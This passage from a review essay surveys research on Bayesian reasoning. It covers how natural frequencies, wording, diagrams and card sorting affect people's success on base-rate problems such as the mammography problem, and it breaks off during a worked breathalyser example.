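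Suppose a statistics course teaches nothing. In a class of 100 students, 50 are strong at mathematics and solve a problem 40% of the time, while the other 50 solve it 10% of the time. If 40 of the strong students and 10 of the others take the course, 34% of those who took it will solve the problem, compared with 16% of those who did not. The course appears to have doubled the success rate, but the difference arises only because more of the strong students took it.

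This gap is nearly as large as the rise from 16% to 37% in the telephone survey, but self-selection of this kind cannot explain that rise, because every student the team phoned had chosen the same course and the team randomly chose whom to call early. Another course or something else in those months could have helped, and weaker students may have dropped out before the last week. The laboratory experiments rule out even these explanations, since people were randomly assigned to training and tested the same day. Together, these studies are good evidence that teaching can cause people to reason more statistically, at least about easy problems.

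The restaurant question is much weaker evidence. The laboratory staff had taken more statistics than the undergraduates, but they were also older, had chosen scientific careers and had earned doctorates. Fong and colleagues acknowledged that intellectual ability could account for part of the difference, and that the scientists might have had more experience of superb restaurants.

Testing the same people twice avoids the problem of comparing different people, but they may improve just because they get older. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) quotes a 1987 review that found college seniors were probably better at critical thinking than freshmen, but could not separate the effect of college from "the maturational effects that occur despite college". The graduate study partly solves this problem by comparing fields. All the students grew two years older, so age alone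 would not explain why psychology students improved so much more than law students. But people who choose psychology might have improved faster anyway.

Dropouts could have distorted the results for the chemistry students. Of the 31 who took the first test at Michigan, only 18 were still enrolled two years later, and those who left were mostly low scorers. The group's average would have risen even if nobody had learned anything. Lehman and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each remaining student's later score with that student's earlier one.

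Matthew Inglis and Adrian Simpson found that new mathematics undergraduates did better at if-then logic than other students, even when the groups had equal intelligence scores. After a year of university mathematics, their scores had changed by only 1.8 percentage points, too little to be reliable. The mathematicians were therefore ahead before university, either because of mathematics at school or because people who reason this way are drawn to the subject.

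The same uncertainty applies to Bayesian problems. In *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) mention their own study, still in preparation in August 2026, which suggests that mathematically trained experts can be highly accurate even when problems are stated in probabilities. They propose comparing experts with novices to learn which methods the experts use. The comparison could identify methods to teach, but it could not show how much of the experts' success came from their training, because people who become mathematicians usually had an aptitude for mathematics already.

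## From 1995: the same problems stated in counts

Most of the doctors, graduates and students described so far read their problems in percentages. In 1995, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that the percentages might cause much of their difficulty. They compared the usual experiments to testing a pocket calculator with binary numbers. The calculator's wrong answers wouldn't show that it can't multiply. Percentages became a common notation only in the nineteenth century, mainly for interest and taxes. Before that, people learned how often things happen by seeing cases one at a time.

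Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave the example of an experienced doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people in her life, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs to remember only the 8 and the 95. She can forget how rare the disease is, because its rarity already makes the 95 much larger than the 8. For someone who learns this way, they wrote, neglecting the base rate is perfectly rational.

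### The arithmetic in each format

The doctor's numbers are those of the mammography problem. Solving that problem in percentages takes five steps: a subtraction to find the share of women without cancer, two multiplications to find the shares of all women who test positive with and without cancer, an addition and a division. Someone who reads it in natural frequencies adds 8 and 95 and answers "8 out of 103". They can skip the first three steps because 8 and 95 are already the two products, scaled to 1,000 women. They also work with whole numbers and don't need to finish the division.

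Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also wrote a short version of each problem. For the cancer problem, the short version in counts gives two figures: 103 of every 1,000 women test positive, and 8 of every 1,000 have cancer and test positive. The reader only has to pick the right two numbers and does no arithmetic. The short version in percentages gives 10.3% and 0.8%, so the reader still has to do one division.

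### Sixty students in Salzburg

The main experiment had 60 paid students at the University of Salzburg, mostly in psychology, with a median age of 21. None knew Bayes' theorem. They worked on 15 problems, including the mammography and cab problems, in two sessions a week apart. Half saw each problem once in the standard percentage version and once in the short count version. The other half saw the standard count version and the short percentage version. Each student therefore had 30 tasks, which took about two hours in total.

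The students wrote down their working as they went, and the researchers used it to score the answers. An answer counted as Bayesian only if it matched the correct figure, rounded up or down to a whole percentage point, and the notes showed a valid method, so lucky guesses did not count. The researchers ignored slips in the final division because they did not want to test arithmetic.

| Bayesian answers | Percentages | Counts |
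|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 16% | 46% |
| Short version | 28% | 50% |

Using counts instead of percentages raised the success rate by 30 percentage points in the standard version, which contains the same three facts in both formats, so the improvement did not come simply from giving students less to read. Shortening the text made much less difference, particularly with counts. The standard percentage version had the lowest success rate on each of the 15 problems.

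The written notes also show that the inverse fallacy was roughly half as common when problems were stated in counts. In the standard percentage version, 23% of answers were the hit rate or within a few points of it, compared with 12% in the standard count version.

Some students found their own methods. One drew a beam to represent all possible cases and cut off a piece for the base rate. He kept a share of that piece equal to the hit rate and a share of the remaining beam equal to the false-alarm rate, then compared the two. He had worked out a pictorial version of Bayes' rule without ever having learned the rule. In a problem about suicide among professors, 9 of 30 students divided the 36 professors who had killed themselves by the 120,000 who had not. The correct divisor is 120,036, but the difference has no practical effect on the answer.

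### Why "1% of women" is not a count

A natural frequency has to come from counting a single population. "1% of women have breast cancer" refers to many women, but it doesn't meet this condition because the other percentages in the problem refer to different groups. The difference becomes clear if a reader simply adds the two figures for positive tests.

| Wording | With cancer | Without cancer | Result of adding and dividing |
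|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 8 of 10 | 95 of 990 | 8 / (8 + 95) = 7.8% |
| Percentages of groups | 80% | 9.6% | 80 / (80 + 9.6) = 89% |
| Rescaled counts | 800 of 1,000 | 96 of 1,000 | 800 / (800 + 96) = 89% |

In the last two rows, both groups have been rescaled to the same size, which researchers call "normalising", so the figures no longer reflect the base rate. The reader has to multiply by the base rate, as in the five steps above. The third row shows that using whole numbers does not by itself remove this step.

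In a separate study, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 72 tasks to each of 15 students at the University of Konstanz. Half the problems stated the probability that one person had a condition, and half stated the percentage of a group that had it. The students solved 12% of the tasks with the first wording and 11% with the second, so describing a group instead of one person made little difference when the numbers were still percentages.

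### The Harvard problem reworked

At about the same time, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the problem that staff at Harvard's teaching hospitals had done badly on. According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who saw the study before it was published in 1996, Cosmides and Tooby made about a dozen versions, and the share of correct answers rose as they replaced more of the probabilities with frequencies. The benefit fell by about half when the problem gave the facts in frequencies but asked for the probability of a single event, or the reverse.

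Cosmides and Tooby tested rescaled counts, as Jacobs (2021) points out in *On the Significance of Information*, although people often cite their study as evidence for natural frequencies. Rescaling does little harm in this problem. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test detects every case, so there is one true positive. A rate of 50 positives per 1,000 healthy people is almost the same as 50 among the 999 who are healthy. A reader can therefore add 1 and 50 without noticing that the figures refer to slightly different groups.

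Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez raised another objection, which Jacobs also reports. The correct answer is 1 out of 51, or about 2%, but someone who wrongly divides the one sick person by the 50 false positives also gets 2%. The same mistake would be noticeable in the mammography problem, where 10 divided by 95 gives 10.5% instead of 7.8%. Some of the success in Cosmides and Tooby's study may therefore have come from a wrong method.

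### Thirty-five papers combined

Over the next twenty years, researchers repeated the comparison with doctors, managers, children and many more students. The share of participants who solved the problems stated in counts ranged from almost none to 90%. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results in a 2017 meta-analysis, which Jacobs's thesis reprints. The meta-analysis covers 35 papers and 9,611 participants, and includes only studies that directly compared natural frequencies with probabilities.

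McDowell and Jacobs used a statistical model, rather than a simple average, to estimate how people would do in the simplest possible study, with one problem, no diagram and participants who were neither students nor professionals. They estimated that 24% would solve the problem when it was stated in counts and 4% when it was stated in probabilities. These estimates are quite uncertain, with plausible ranges of 13% to 40% for counts and 1% to 14% for probabilities. The odds of a correct answer are about seven times as high with counts.

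The model also estimates how success changes when a study departs from this baseline in one respect.

| Type of study | Counts | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24% | 4% |
| Diagram added | 47% | 26% |
| Short version of the problem | 36% | 15% |
| Each person solves problems in both formats | 37% | 3% |
| Students or professionals | 31% | 7% |
| Question asked in the other format | 22% | 2% |
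| Correct answer must come with correct working | 22% | 5% |

Only the diagrams have an effect clearly above zero in both formats. With a diagram, people who read probabilities do about as well as people who read counts without one. The other differences could be due to chance, including the small effect of a mismatched question. That small effect seems to contradict Cosmides and Tooby, but few of the 35 papers tested such questions.

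The row for students and professionals is relevant to whether people fail because they never studied probability. McDowell and Jacobs grouped university students, doctors and managers together as "experts" and compared them with children, older adults and the general public. The experts did only slightly better. The comparison is crude, because it puts first-year literature students in the same group as hospital physicians, and only 38 of the 226 success rates came from non-experts. Still, it gives no sign that education makes up for a difficult format, and changing the format helped people far more than being in the expert group did.

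Skill with numbers seems to matter more. In the few studies that measured numeracy, people with low scores solved 26% of problems stated in counts and 4% of those stated in probabilities, while people with high scores solved 51% and 15%.

Paying for correct answers may help too. Unpaid participants solved 41% of problems stated in counts and 10% of those stated in probabilities. These figures are higher than the baseline because this part of the analysis did not adjust for other differences between studies. A flat fee for taking part changed little, but when pay depended on performance, the rates were 64% and 21%. Only two papers tested performance-based pay. Gary Brase found that it helped mainly with counts, while Eamonn Ferguson and Chris Starmer found that it helped with both formats.

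McDowell and Jacobs were surprised to find that people did better on problems with three possibilities than on problems with two, which should be easier. Most of the three-possibility problems were about a machine that inspects gemstones. The machine keeps every clear stone and rejects every cracked one, so only the blurred stones need any thought. If a third of the stones are of each kind and the machine keeps half the blurred ones, then two thirds of the stones it keeps are clear. Many people can see this by imagining a cake cut into thirds. Success rates depend heavily on the chosen numbers, as the gemstone results illustrate, so neither 24% nor 4% is a fixed property of human reasoning.

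### Why 4% and not 16%

The Salzburg students solved 16% of the standard problems stated in percentages, compared with 4% in the meta-analysis. The main reason is that the 4% is for a plainer study, while the Salzburg students were at university, worked through 15 problems in each format and had as much time as they wanted. McDowell and Jacobs estimate that each additional problem raises success by about half a percentage point with probabilities and one point with counts, perhaps because people try different methods until one works.

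Adding up the relevant adjustments gives only a rough check, because the model works in odds and all the estimates are uncertain. For probabilities, the baseline of 4% rises by 7 points for the 14 additional problems and by 3 for using students, while the remaining adjustments cancel out. This gives 14%, close to the observed 16%. For counts, the same sum gives 56%, above the observed 46%. Success also varied within Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's own paper, where the students in Konstanz solved only 6% of the standard problems.

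The scoring rule can also change the share of people counted as correct. Simon McNair and Aidan Feeney compared two ways of marking answers to problems in percentages. Hardly anyone gave the exact figure, but more people passed when any answer within 5 percentage points counted as correct. That margin can be generous. In the mammography problem, every answer from 3% to 12% would pass, including a guess of 10%. In the Harvard problem, where the answer is 2%, someone could pass by repeating the base rate of 0.1%.

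McDowell and Jacobs found almost no effect of strict scoring, but they used "strict" only for studies that required both an exact answer and correct working. They put all other studies in the lenient group, including those that required an exact answer without checking the method. Their result suggests that few people reach the exact answer by luck. It is little help in estimating how many more would pass if researchers accepted answers within 5 points of the correct one.

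### Why most people still fail

At baseline, about three quarters of people get the problem wrong even when it is stated in counts. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, note that the standard version requires a single addition of whole numbers, which undergraduates and even children can manage. They suggest that many people either do not see what to add or are unwilling to make the effort.

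Small increases in the number of steps have large effects on accuracy. Shahar Ayal and Ruth Beyth-Marom (2014) gave people problems in counts but varied which numbers they supplied, which changed how many steps the answer took. When it took one step, 55% of people were right, compared with 10% when it took four. Girotto and Gonzalez made a smaller change, telling people how many healthy people tested negative instead of how many tested positive. In the mammography problem, this would mean supplying 895 instead of 95, so that the reader first has to subtract 895 from 990. The extra subtraction reduced success from 53% to 35%.

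This helps explain why percentages, which require five steps, are so difficult. It can't be a full explanation, because researchers have seldom varied the number of steps in the same way with percentages. It also doesn't explain why half the answers to the short count version in Salzburg were wrong, even though that version supplied both numbers and left nothing to calculate. About a third of all answers to that version divided the right count of people by the whole population, or were within a few points of that result. In the mammography problem, this means answering "8 out of 1,000" instead of "8 out of 103".

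These students had worked out how many women had cancer and a positive result, but had not realised that the question was only about women who test positive. Later research by Alaina Talboy and Sandra Schneider fits this. Fenwick and colleagues report that nearly everyone who failed in Talboy and Schneider's studies had taken a number straight from the problem, such as the total number of people.

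The need to choose the right group may also explain why counts do not help with every question. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* (2024) looked at joint probabilities, such as the 0.8% chance (8 out of 1,000) that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. Probabilities produced more correct answers than counts in three of the five ways of presenting the information. A reader who sees "8 out of 10 women with cancer test positive" has the right 8 but must replace the 10 with 1,000.

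### Turning counts back into percentages

People can also lose the advantage of counts by converting them into probabilities before they start. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) noticed that some participants had done this when they reread questionnaires from earlier studies. To find out how common it was, they gave two problems to 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics.

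In one problem, students had to work out how likely a person with fresh needle marks is to be addicted to heroin. In the version stated in counts, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted. All 10 have needle marks, as do 190 of the other 99,990, so the answer is 10 out of 200, or 5%. The other problem was about drunk drivers and accidents. Each student received one problem in counts and the other in percentages. They had a pocket calculator and no time limit, and wrote down every calculation. For the first problem they drew a tree diagram, and for the second they could use one printed on the page.

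Weber and colleagues wanted students to be free to use either counts or probabilities. When a problem gave counts, they asked what proportion of people with needle marks were addicted, which a student could answer with "5%" or "10 out of 200". When it gave percentages, they mentioned a sample of 100,000 people at the start so that students could easily work out counts. They classified each solution by how the student calculated the total in the denominator, which was the crucial step. A student who added 10 and 190 had used counts, and one who multiplied percentages had used probabilities.

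| Problem stated in | Student worked in | Share of solutions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 51% | 61% |
| Counts | Probabilities | 49% | 9% |
| Percentages | Counts | 18% | 53% |
| Percentages | Probabilities | 82% | 13% |

The format students worked in predicted their success better than the format they were given. Half the students who received counts converted them to probabilities, and hardly any of these students got the answer right. The few who converted probabilities to counts did almost as well as those who had counts from the beginning.

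Weber and colleagues blame a habit from school. The German textbooks they examined often use probabilities to solve problems that are stated in counts, and students see counts less often as they advance. The researchers had the impression, from their courses for mathematics teachers, that most teachers did not know about natural frequencies. Students may come to think that using probabilities is the only method, the easiest one, or the only one that is proper mathematics.

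Psychologists call such a fixed habit an *Einstellung*, after experiments that Abraham Luchins published in 1942. He asked people to measure amounts of water with three jars and showed them a complicated method that worked for the first five problems. Most people kept using it on later problems that had a much simpler solution. Many could not solve the eighth problem, because only the simple method worked there.

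If this explanation is right, some people fail because of what they studied. But the students chose how to work, so the table does not prove that converting the counts caused the failures. Perhaps weaker students were more likely to convert, though this is less likely given that a stronger and a weaker group worked in counts about equally often. The 42 students training to teach at academic secondary schools, who take more demanding mathematics courses, solved 50% of the problems and worked in counts in 32% of their solutions. The other students solved 21% and worked in counts in 35% of theirs.

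The 49% figure may also be higher than in other experiments, because Weber and colleagues asked for a proportion. Most researchers who use counts ask "how many of these women?" and print "___ out of ___" for the answer, which discourages conversion. Weber and colleagues also suspect that the tree diagrams reminded students of the probability trees they had drawn at school, and some students did write percentages on the branches of a tree that already contained counts. A habit learned in school can't explain the errors of people who never acquired it, and even among the Regensburg students who kept to counts, about four in ten got the answer wrong.

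## From 1999: why counts help, and what else does

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) wrote that there seemed to be a consensus that counts help people solve Bayesian problems. Researchers were now arguing about why they help.

One explanation is that the human mind is adapted to counts met in experience, like those of the doctor in a society without writing. Cosmides and Tooby proposed the strongest version, in which evolution gave the mind a special mechanism that takes in and produces frequencies. In a milder version, *Why frequencies are natural* (Butterworth, 2007) argues that the brain has a specialised mechanism for the sizes of sets, whereas people find rates hard to learn and understand.

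The other explanation is that counts help because they show the nested sets. In 1999, Philip Johnson-Laird and colleagues argued that people solve such problems by imagining the possible cases and picking out the subset that the question is about. The phrase "8 of the 10 women with cancer" makes that subset easy to pick out, but a diagram or a clearer sentence might too.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the mind has a mechanism for frequencies, counts should help more than any other wording, and people should benefit without much ability or effort. If counts help because they show the sets, any wording that shows the sets should help, counts that hide them should not, and people who reason well in general should do better.

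### Chances in place of people

In *Solving probabilistic and statistical problems*, Girotto and Gonzalez (2001) tried to show the sets without mentioning frequencies, by describing a single person's chances. In their example, someone who takes a test has 4 chances out of 100 of having an infection. A positive result is associated with 3 of those 4 chances and 12 of the other 96. If the result is positive, the person therefore has 3 chances out of 15, or 20%, of being infected.

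They also compared a one-step question with a two-part question. The one-step question asked for the chances, as "___ out of ___", that a man called Pierre was infected if he tested positive. The two-part question first asked in how many of the 100 chances Pierre would test positive, and then in how many of those he would be infected. Barbey and Sloman (2007) report the results from students at the University of Provence in *Base-rate respect*, a review of the debate.

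| Correct answers | One-step question | Two-part question |
|---|---|---|
| Chances | 8% | 43% |
| Counts of people | 18% | 58% |

The question asked affected students' performance far more than whether the problem used chances or counts of people. Students did 10 and 15 points better with counts, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Only 40 students answered each question about chances, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

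In another of their studies, Girotto and Gonzalez used counts from separate samples, which do not fit inside one another. None of the 20 participants given these counts solved the problem, nor did any of another 20 given percentages. This result fits the nested-sets account, but it does not contradict Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who had excluded such counts from their definition of natural frequencies.

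In *Representation facilitates reasoning*, Hoffrage, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2002) called "nested sets" a vague label for the basic properties of natural frequencies. They argued that chances are really natural frequencies, since the numbers are identical. A true probability can be simplified from 3 out of 4 to 75%, but simplifying the chances would remove the base rate, as rescaling counts does.

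In their rejoinder, *Chances and frequencies in probabilistic reasoning*, Girotto and Gonzalez maintained that people can solve probability problems when the probabilities are expressed as numbers of chances. Barbey and Sloman use playing cards to illustrate how chances differ in meaning from frequencies. The chances of drawing an ace are 4 out of 52 because of what is in the pack, whether or not anyone has ever drawn a card. Finding one ace in ten draws is a frequency.

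Both sides are partly right. Chances mean something different from frequencies but involve the same arithmetic, so the experiment shows that people can succeed even when the problem doesn't describe observed cases. It can't show that the sets help independently of the easier arithmetic.

Readers might also mentally convert the chances back into cases. Gary Brase tested this in 2008 by comparing counts with chances and asking people how they had understood the chances. People still did better with counts, and those who read the chances as frequencies did better than those who read them as one person's probability. But people chose their own reading, and those who were better at the problem may also have been more likely to read the chances as frequencies.

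### Percentages with the sets on show

A stricter test keeps the percentages and only makes the sets clearer. Steven Sloman and colleagues did this in 2003 with problems like the one from Harvard. With ordinary percentages, 20% of people answered correctly. When the wording showed how the groups fitted together and the question asked about "a person found to have a positive result", 48% did, close to the 51% who were right with counts. Percentages shown with a drawing of nested circles also led to 48% correct answers. Laura Macchi had found something similar in 2000. With the usual percentages, 6% of people were right, compared with 33% to 36% for percentages that clearly referred to parts of one population and 40% for counts.

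These results favour the nested-sets account, but each group had only 25 to 48 people. When Sloman's team repeated the count version, the success rate fell to 31%, which was not reliably higher than the rate with percentages. Also, as described earlier, a wrong method can give almost the right answer to problems like Harvard's.

Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, point out another difficulty with Macchi's test, which gave the base rate as a count and so may have prompted people to turn the percentages into counts too. The three researchers ran a larger test, using a clearly worded problem about prenatal screening with easy numbers. In the problem, 10% of the unborn children have Down syndrome, and the screening test is positive for 80% of the women carrying them and 20% of the others. The products are 8% and 18%, so the answer is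 8 out of 26, or 31%.

Of the 172 people who read this problem in counts, 23% solved it, compared with 4% of the 164 who read it in percentages with equivalent wording. Making the sets clear is therefore not always enough. The people given percentages still had to realise that they needed to do two multiplications, and then do them.

### An argument about what was new

Barbey and Sloman tried to settle the dispute with a wider theory. They proposed that people reason in two ways. One uses associations, such as Jack's resemblance to a typical engineer. The other takes more effort and applies rules, including simple rules about sets. In their view, people neglect base rates when they rely on association, and they are more likely to use rules when a problem displays its sets.

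If so, displaying the sets should also help with problems that involve no probabilities, and Barbey and Sloman cite several cases where it does. In one experiment, people learned that all flowers are susceptible to a certain pest. Many did not conclude that all roses are susceptible, even though they believed roses are flowers. They did draw that conclusion when the text included the sentence "roses are flowers". In another experiment, people read statements of the form "Some A are not B", and in 90% of responses they wrongly accepted the reverse, "Some B are not A". When circles represented the statements, fewer than 5% of people made this mistake.

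Barbey and Sloman also give an example in which counts make an uninformative symptom look informative. Suppose that 640 of 800 patients with a disease have the symptom, and so do 160 of 200 patients without the disease. The symptom doesn't help identify who is ill, because 80% of each group has it, and percentages make this obvious. Counts are less convenient for judging the strength of evidence than for finding a posterior.

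The strong version of the adaptation account does not easily explain differences between people. An automatic mechanism for frequencies should work for nearly everyone. But in their review, Fenwick and colleagues report that people with better working memory and higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test do better even when problems are in counts. Brase answers that such people are better at turning a written problem into a form that suits the mind's natural way of reasoning. That is possible, but the account would then be compatible with almost any link between ability and success, which weakens its prediction.

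Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied in a commentary published with Barbey and Sloman's article. They wrote that they had derived the predictions in their 1995 paper from the arithmetic, and had used evolution only as a general framework for finding questions. The formula in that paper already divided one set by a larger set containing it. They had also tested short versions in percentages that gave the two products directly, so they had never claimed that only frequencies could help. In their view, Barbey and Sloman had confused natural frequencies with frequencies of any kind, then presented the original explanation as a new one. They compared the two ways of reasoning to black boxes, because Barbey and Sloman had not specified how either worked.

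The reply is right about the arithmetic, which the previous section took from the 1995 paper. But that paper also argued that mental procedures had evolved to handle frequencies, and Cosmides and Tooby went further, so the critics were attacking a position that people had actually taken. In their response, Barbey and Sloman noted general agreement that clarifying the relations between sets reduces base-rate neglect, but much less agreement that this requires two systems. *Commentary on Barbey & Sloman (2007)*, by Keren, van Rooij and Schul, raised the possibility that neither framework could be defended.

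Both sides would recommend counts from a single population, so their remaining disagreement matters little to someone writing a leaflet about a medical test. Experiments with written problems are also a poor way to find out how the mind evolved, because a wording can be easy to understand for many reasons.

### A cause for the false alarms

The story in a problem plays little part in either account. In 2007, Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people reason about causes and try to fit each number into a causal story. In the mammography problem, the hit rate fits easily, because cancer causes positive mammograms. The 9.6% has no obvious place, because the text does not explain why a healthy woman would test positive.

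Krynski and Tenenbaum therefore explained why false positives occur, telling readers that harmless cysts can also produce a positive mammogram. The share of correct answers rose from 16% to 42%. With this explanation, readers can compare how common the two possible causes of a positive result are. This extends the older finding that people use a base rate more when it suggests a cause, as they did with the accident record of the Green cabs.

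Later results were weaker. Simon McNair and Aidan Feeney found in 2015 that a causal explanation helped only people who were good with numbers. Brett Hayes and colleagues found that it sometimes made errors smaller without leading people to the exact answer. They concluded that the explanation draws attention to the false alarms but doesn't ensure that people combine them correctly with the other figures.

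Sirota and colleagues tested the idea on a problem, stated in counts, about a genetic test for diabetes. They added a sentence explaining that some positive results come from harmless gene variants. Only 3.5% of the 256 people who read it solved the problem, compared with 1.9% of the 261 who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The problem may have been too hard for the explanation to help. Still, with results this mixed, a causal explanation seems to help modestly when people can already do most of the problem.

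### The same counts in different words

Some researchers think many people fail earlier, when they read the text. Eric Johnson and Elisabet Tubau found in 2013 that removing unnecessary words improved performance with both counts and percentages. Nearly 90% of their students with high numeracy solved a short problem about red and green apples. Those with low numeracy succeeded only when both the text and the numbers were very simple.

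Johnson and Tubau also explain how a reader can fall into the inverse fallacy. Someone who matches the question to the most similar sentence in the mammography text will answer "8 out of 10". To answer correctly, the reader has to compare the 8 with a different total.

Alvitta Ottley and colleagues compared several text-only versions of one problem. In some, the story was told differently, and others included intermediate questions that led the reader through the groups. According to Fenwick and colleagues, the success rate ranged from about 5% to over 40% across the versions.

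Sirota and colleagues studied wording most thoroughly, in seven experiments with 4,909 British adults. They reworded medical problems from earlier research without changing the numbers or the format. The table applies their changes to the mammography problem.

| | Standard style | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10 out of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. | 10 out of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. |
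| Hits | If a woman has breast cancer, it is not certain that her mammogram will be positive. More precisely, 8 of every 10 such women have a positive mammogram. | 8 women have a positive mammogram out of the 10 women with breast cancer. |
| False alarms | If a woman does not have breast cancer, she may still have a positive mammogram. More precisely, 95 of every 990 such women do. | In addition to those 8 women, 95 women have a positive mammogram out of the remaining 990, who do not have breast cancer. |
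| Question | Here is a new sample of women with a positive mammogram. How many of these women have breast cancer? | Here is a new sample of women with a positive mammogram. How many women have breast cancer out of the women with a positive mammogram? |

The reworded version puts each number next to the group it describes, so the reader no longer has to work out who "such women" are. It drops the "if" sentences and uses "in addition" to suggest that the two groups of positives belong together. The question names its groups in the same order as the blanks in the answer, "___ out of ___".

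| Problem, stated in counts | Experiments | Correct, standard wording | Correct, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test for diabetes | 2 | 1–2% | 10–11% |
| Prenatal test for Down syndrome | 3 | 2–4% | 21–28% |
| Test for an unnamed genetic illness | 1 | 4% | 13% |

In the remaining experiment, which combined the new wording with a causal explanation and another change to the question, 12% of people answered correctly. Across the seven experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about ten times as high with the new wording, a larger ratio than the meta-analysis found for counts over percentages. With the standard wording, counts had no reliable advantage over percentages.

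Sirota and colleagues tested the changes separately on the Down syndrome problem. Rewriting only the question gave 6% correct answers, not reliably better than the 2% for the original. Rewriting only the facts gave 11%, and rewriting both gave 21%. In the experiment with easier numbers, 23% still succeeded after the researchers removed the repeated figure from "in addition to those 8 women", a phrase that might give away the method. The original version of that problem had a 4% success rate.

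These results cast some doubt on the explanation that people fail because they never studied probability. In the first experiment, 62% of participants had a degree, yet only 2 of the 198 who read the standard count version solved it. Arithmetic wasn't the obstacle either. After the Down syndrome problem, 849 people had to work out "12 out of (12 + 799)", the calculation the problem required, and 87% got it right, although only 10% had solved the problem. They earned 30 pence for a three-minute task, so some may not have read the problem carefully, but most made enough effort to do the calculation.

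The hardest part of the original problem was choosing 12 and 799 from the numbers in the text, and the sum already included both. Of the same 849 people, 181 answered the original problem with the base rate, 15 out of 10,000. Another 53 answered 12 out of 10,000, the equivalent of "8 out of 1,000" in the mammography problem.

Differences in wording also make earlier results harder to interpret. In the usual mammography problem, the percentage version has "if" sentences and the count version doesn't, so wording may explain some of the gap in performance between them. It can't explain all of it, because people still did clearly better with counts when Sirota and colleagues used equivalent wording for both.

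### Diagrams

A diagram can show which groups belong together, so people don't have to work it out from the wording. Cosmides and Tooby gave people a problem in counts with a grid of 100 squares, some already filled in to represent the data, and 76% solved it. When people had to fill in the squares themselves first, 92% solved it.

Researchers have also used icon arrays, in which each small picture stands for one person. If the mind is adapted to counting separate objects, lifelike icons should work best. Fenwick and colleagues describe two studies by Sirota and colleagues that varied how realistic the icons looked but not their layout. Realism made no difference. The arrays helped only when they showed relations between groups that the text had left unclear, which fits the nested-sets account better.

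Drawing does not always help. Vallée-Tourangeau, Abadie and Vallée-Tourangeau (2015), in *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, cite an experiment in which bar charts may have made performance worse when people had to complete the charts themselves. A bar chart can show the size of each group without showing which groups are part of others.

The probability tree that German students learn at school has a different problem, which is that it does not show the answer. A double tree adds an upside-down tree below the familiar one. The upper tree divides all the women by cancer and then by test result. The lower tree divides the same women by test result first, into 103 positive and 897 negative, and then by cancer. The two trees meet in the middle at the same four groups, so the 8 women with cancer and a positive result are connected upwards to the 10 with cancer and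 downwards to the 103 with a positive result.

Kunzelmann and colleagues gave completed double trees to advanced medical students. The students solved 80% of the problems when the trees showed counts and 73% when they showed probabilities. A related layout called a net diagram gave 70% with probabilities. The two rates for probabilities are among the highest in the literature, but the task was easier than usual because the diagrams already contained every number the students needed, including the posterior. The students only had to find and interpret the right number, and they still failed on more than a quarter of the problems with probability double trees.

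Kunzelmann and colleagues suggest that the students did well because medical training had taught them to distinguish the chance of disease given a positive test from similar quantities. If so, such training helps, at least when a diagram makes calculation unnecessary. Doctors with the same kind of training still did badly when given only a few lines of text, so the knowledge may be hard to use without a diagram.

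### Sorting cards by hand

Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues blamed people's errors on the pen-and-paper format, in which people have to keep most of the problem in mind while rearranging it. They ran five experiments with packs of specially made cards to test whether people would do better if they could rearrange the information physically.

In one problem, 12 of the 20 pupils at a school watch too much television. Of those 12, 6 wear glasses, as do 2 of the other 8. The task is to find how many of the pupils with glasses watch too much television. Using cards that stand for the pupils, a person can put everyone with glasses in one pile of 8 and then count the 6 who watch too much television. Making the pile helps the person see who belongs in the total, which many readers of the mammography problem miss.

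The first experiment took place in a public library with 90 people, nearly all of them undergraduates in the social sciences and humanities. Half the conditions offered only paper and pencil, and the other half also offered the cards. Nobody received instruction in probability. The cards substantially improved performance when the problems were stated in counts, and a second experiment found the same when they were stated in probabilities. But people could have counted the cards in the second experiment too, so their success does not show that they were reasoning in percentages.

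Further experiments showed that the benefit did not come merely from having every group represented in the pack, from the countable layout that sorting produced, or from greater interest in the task. It also appeared with different kinds of cards and with numbers that did not match the cards exactly. People did better when they spent more time moving the cards into new arrangements, and worse when they mostly pointed at them, apparently trying to solve the problem in their heads. But people who already understood the problem may have known how to sort the cards, so the videos of participants' behaviour cannot prove that sorting produced the understanding. The comparison with paper and pencil is stronger evidence, because people were randomly assigned to receive the cards.

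## From 2001: short courses in Bayesian reasoning

Clearer wording, diagrams and cards help people with problems that someone else has prepared. Outside the laboratory, a patient or a lawyer usually gets only a few percentages. Researchers have therefore tried to teach people a method they can use on their own. Their courses take between a few minutes and two hours, far less than a university course in statistics, but they deal with Bayesian problems directly.

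Better scores after a course do not prove that the course worked. People may improve just because they have taken a similar test before, so a study needs an untrained comparison group. They may also forget the method within weeks, and those who return for a later test may be more motivated or more able than those who don't. Few studies guard against all of these problems.

### Two lessons on one problem

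In a trial by Steib and colleagues, law students practised working out how likely someone with a positive breathalyser test is to be drunk. In their example, 10% of the people who take the test are drunk, and the test is positive for 93% of drunk people and 50% of sober ones.

A formula lesson teaches students to label each number and insert it into Bayes' rule. Here P(H) is 10%, P(D|H) is 93% and P(D|not H) is 50%. The student works out that P(not H) is 90% and then calculates:

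0.10 × 0.93 / (0.10 × 0.93 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.093 / 0.543 = 17%

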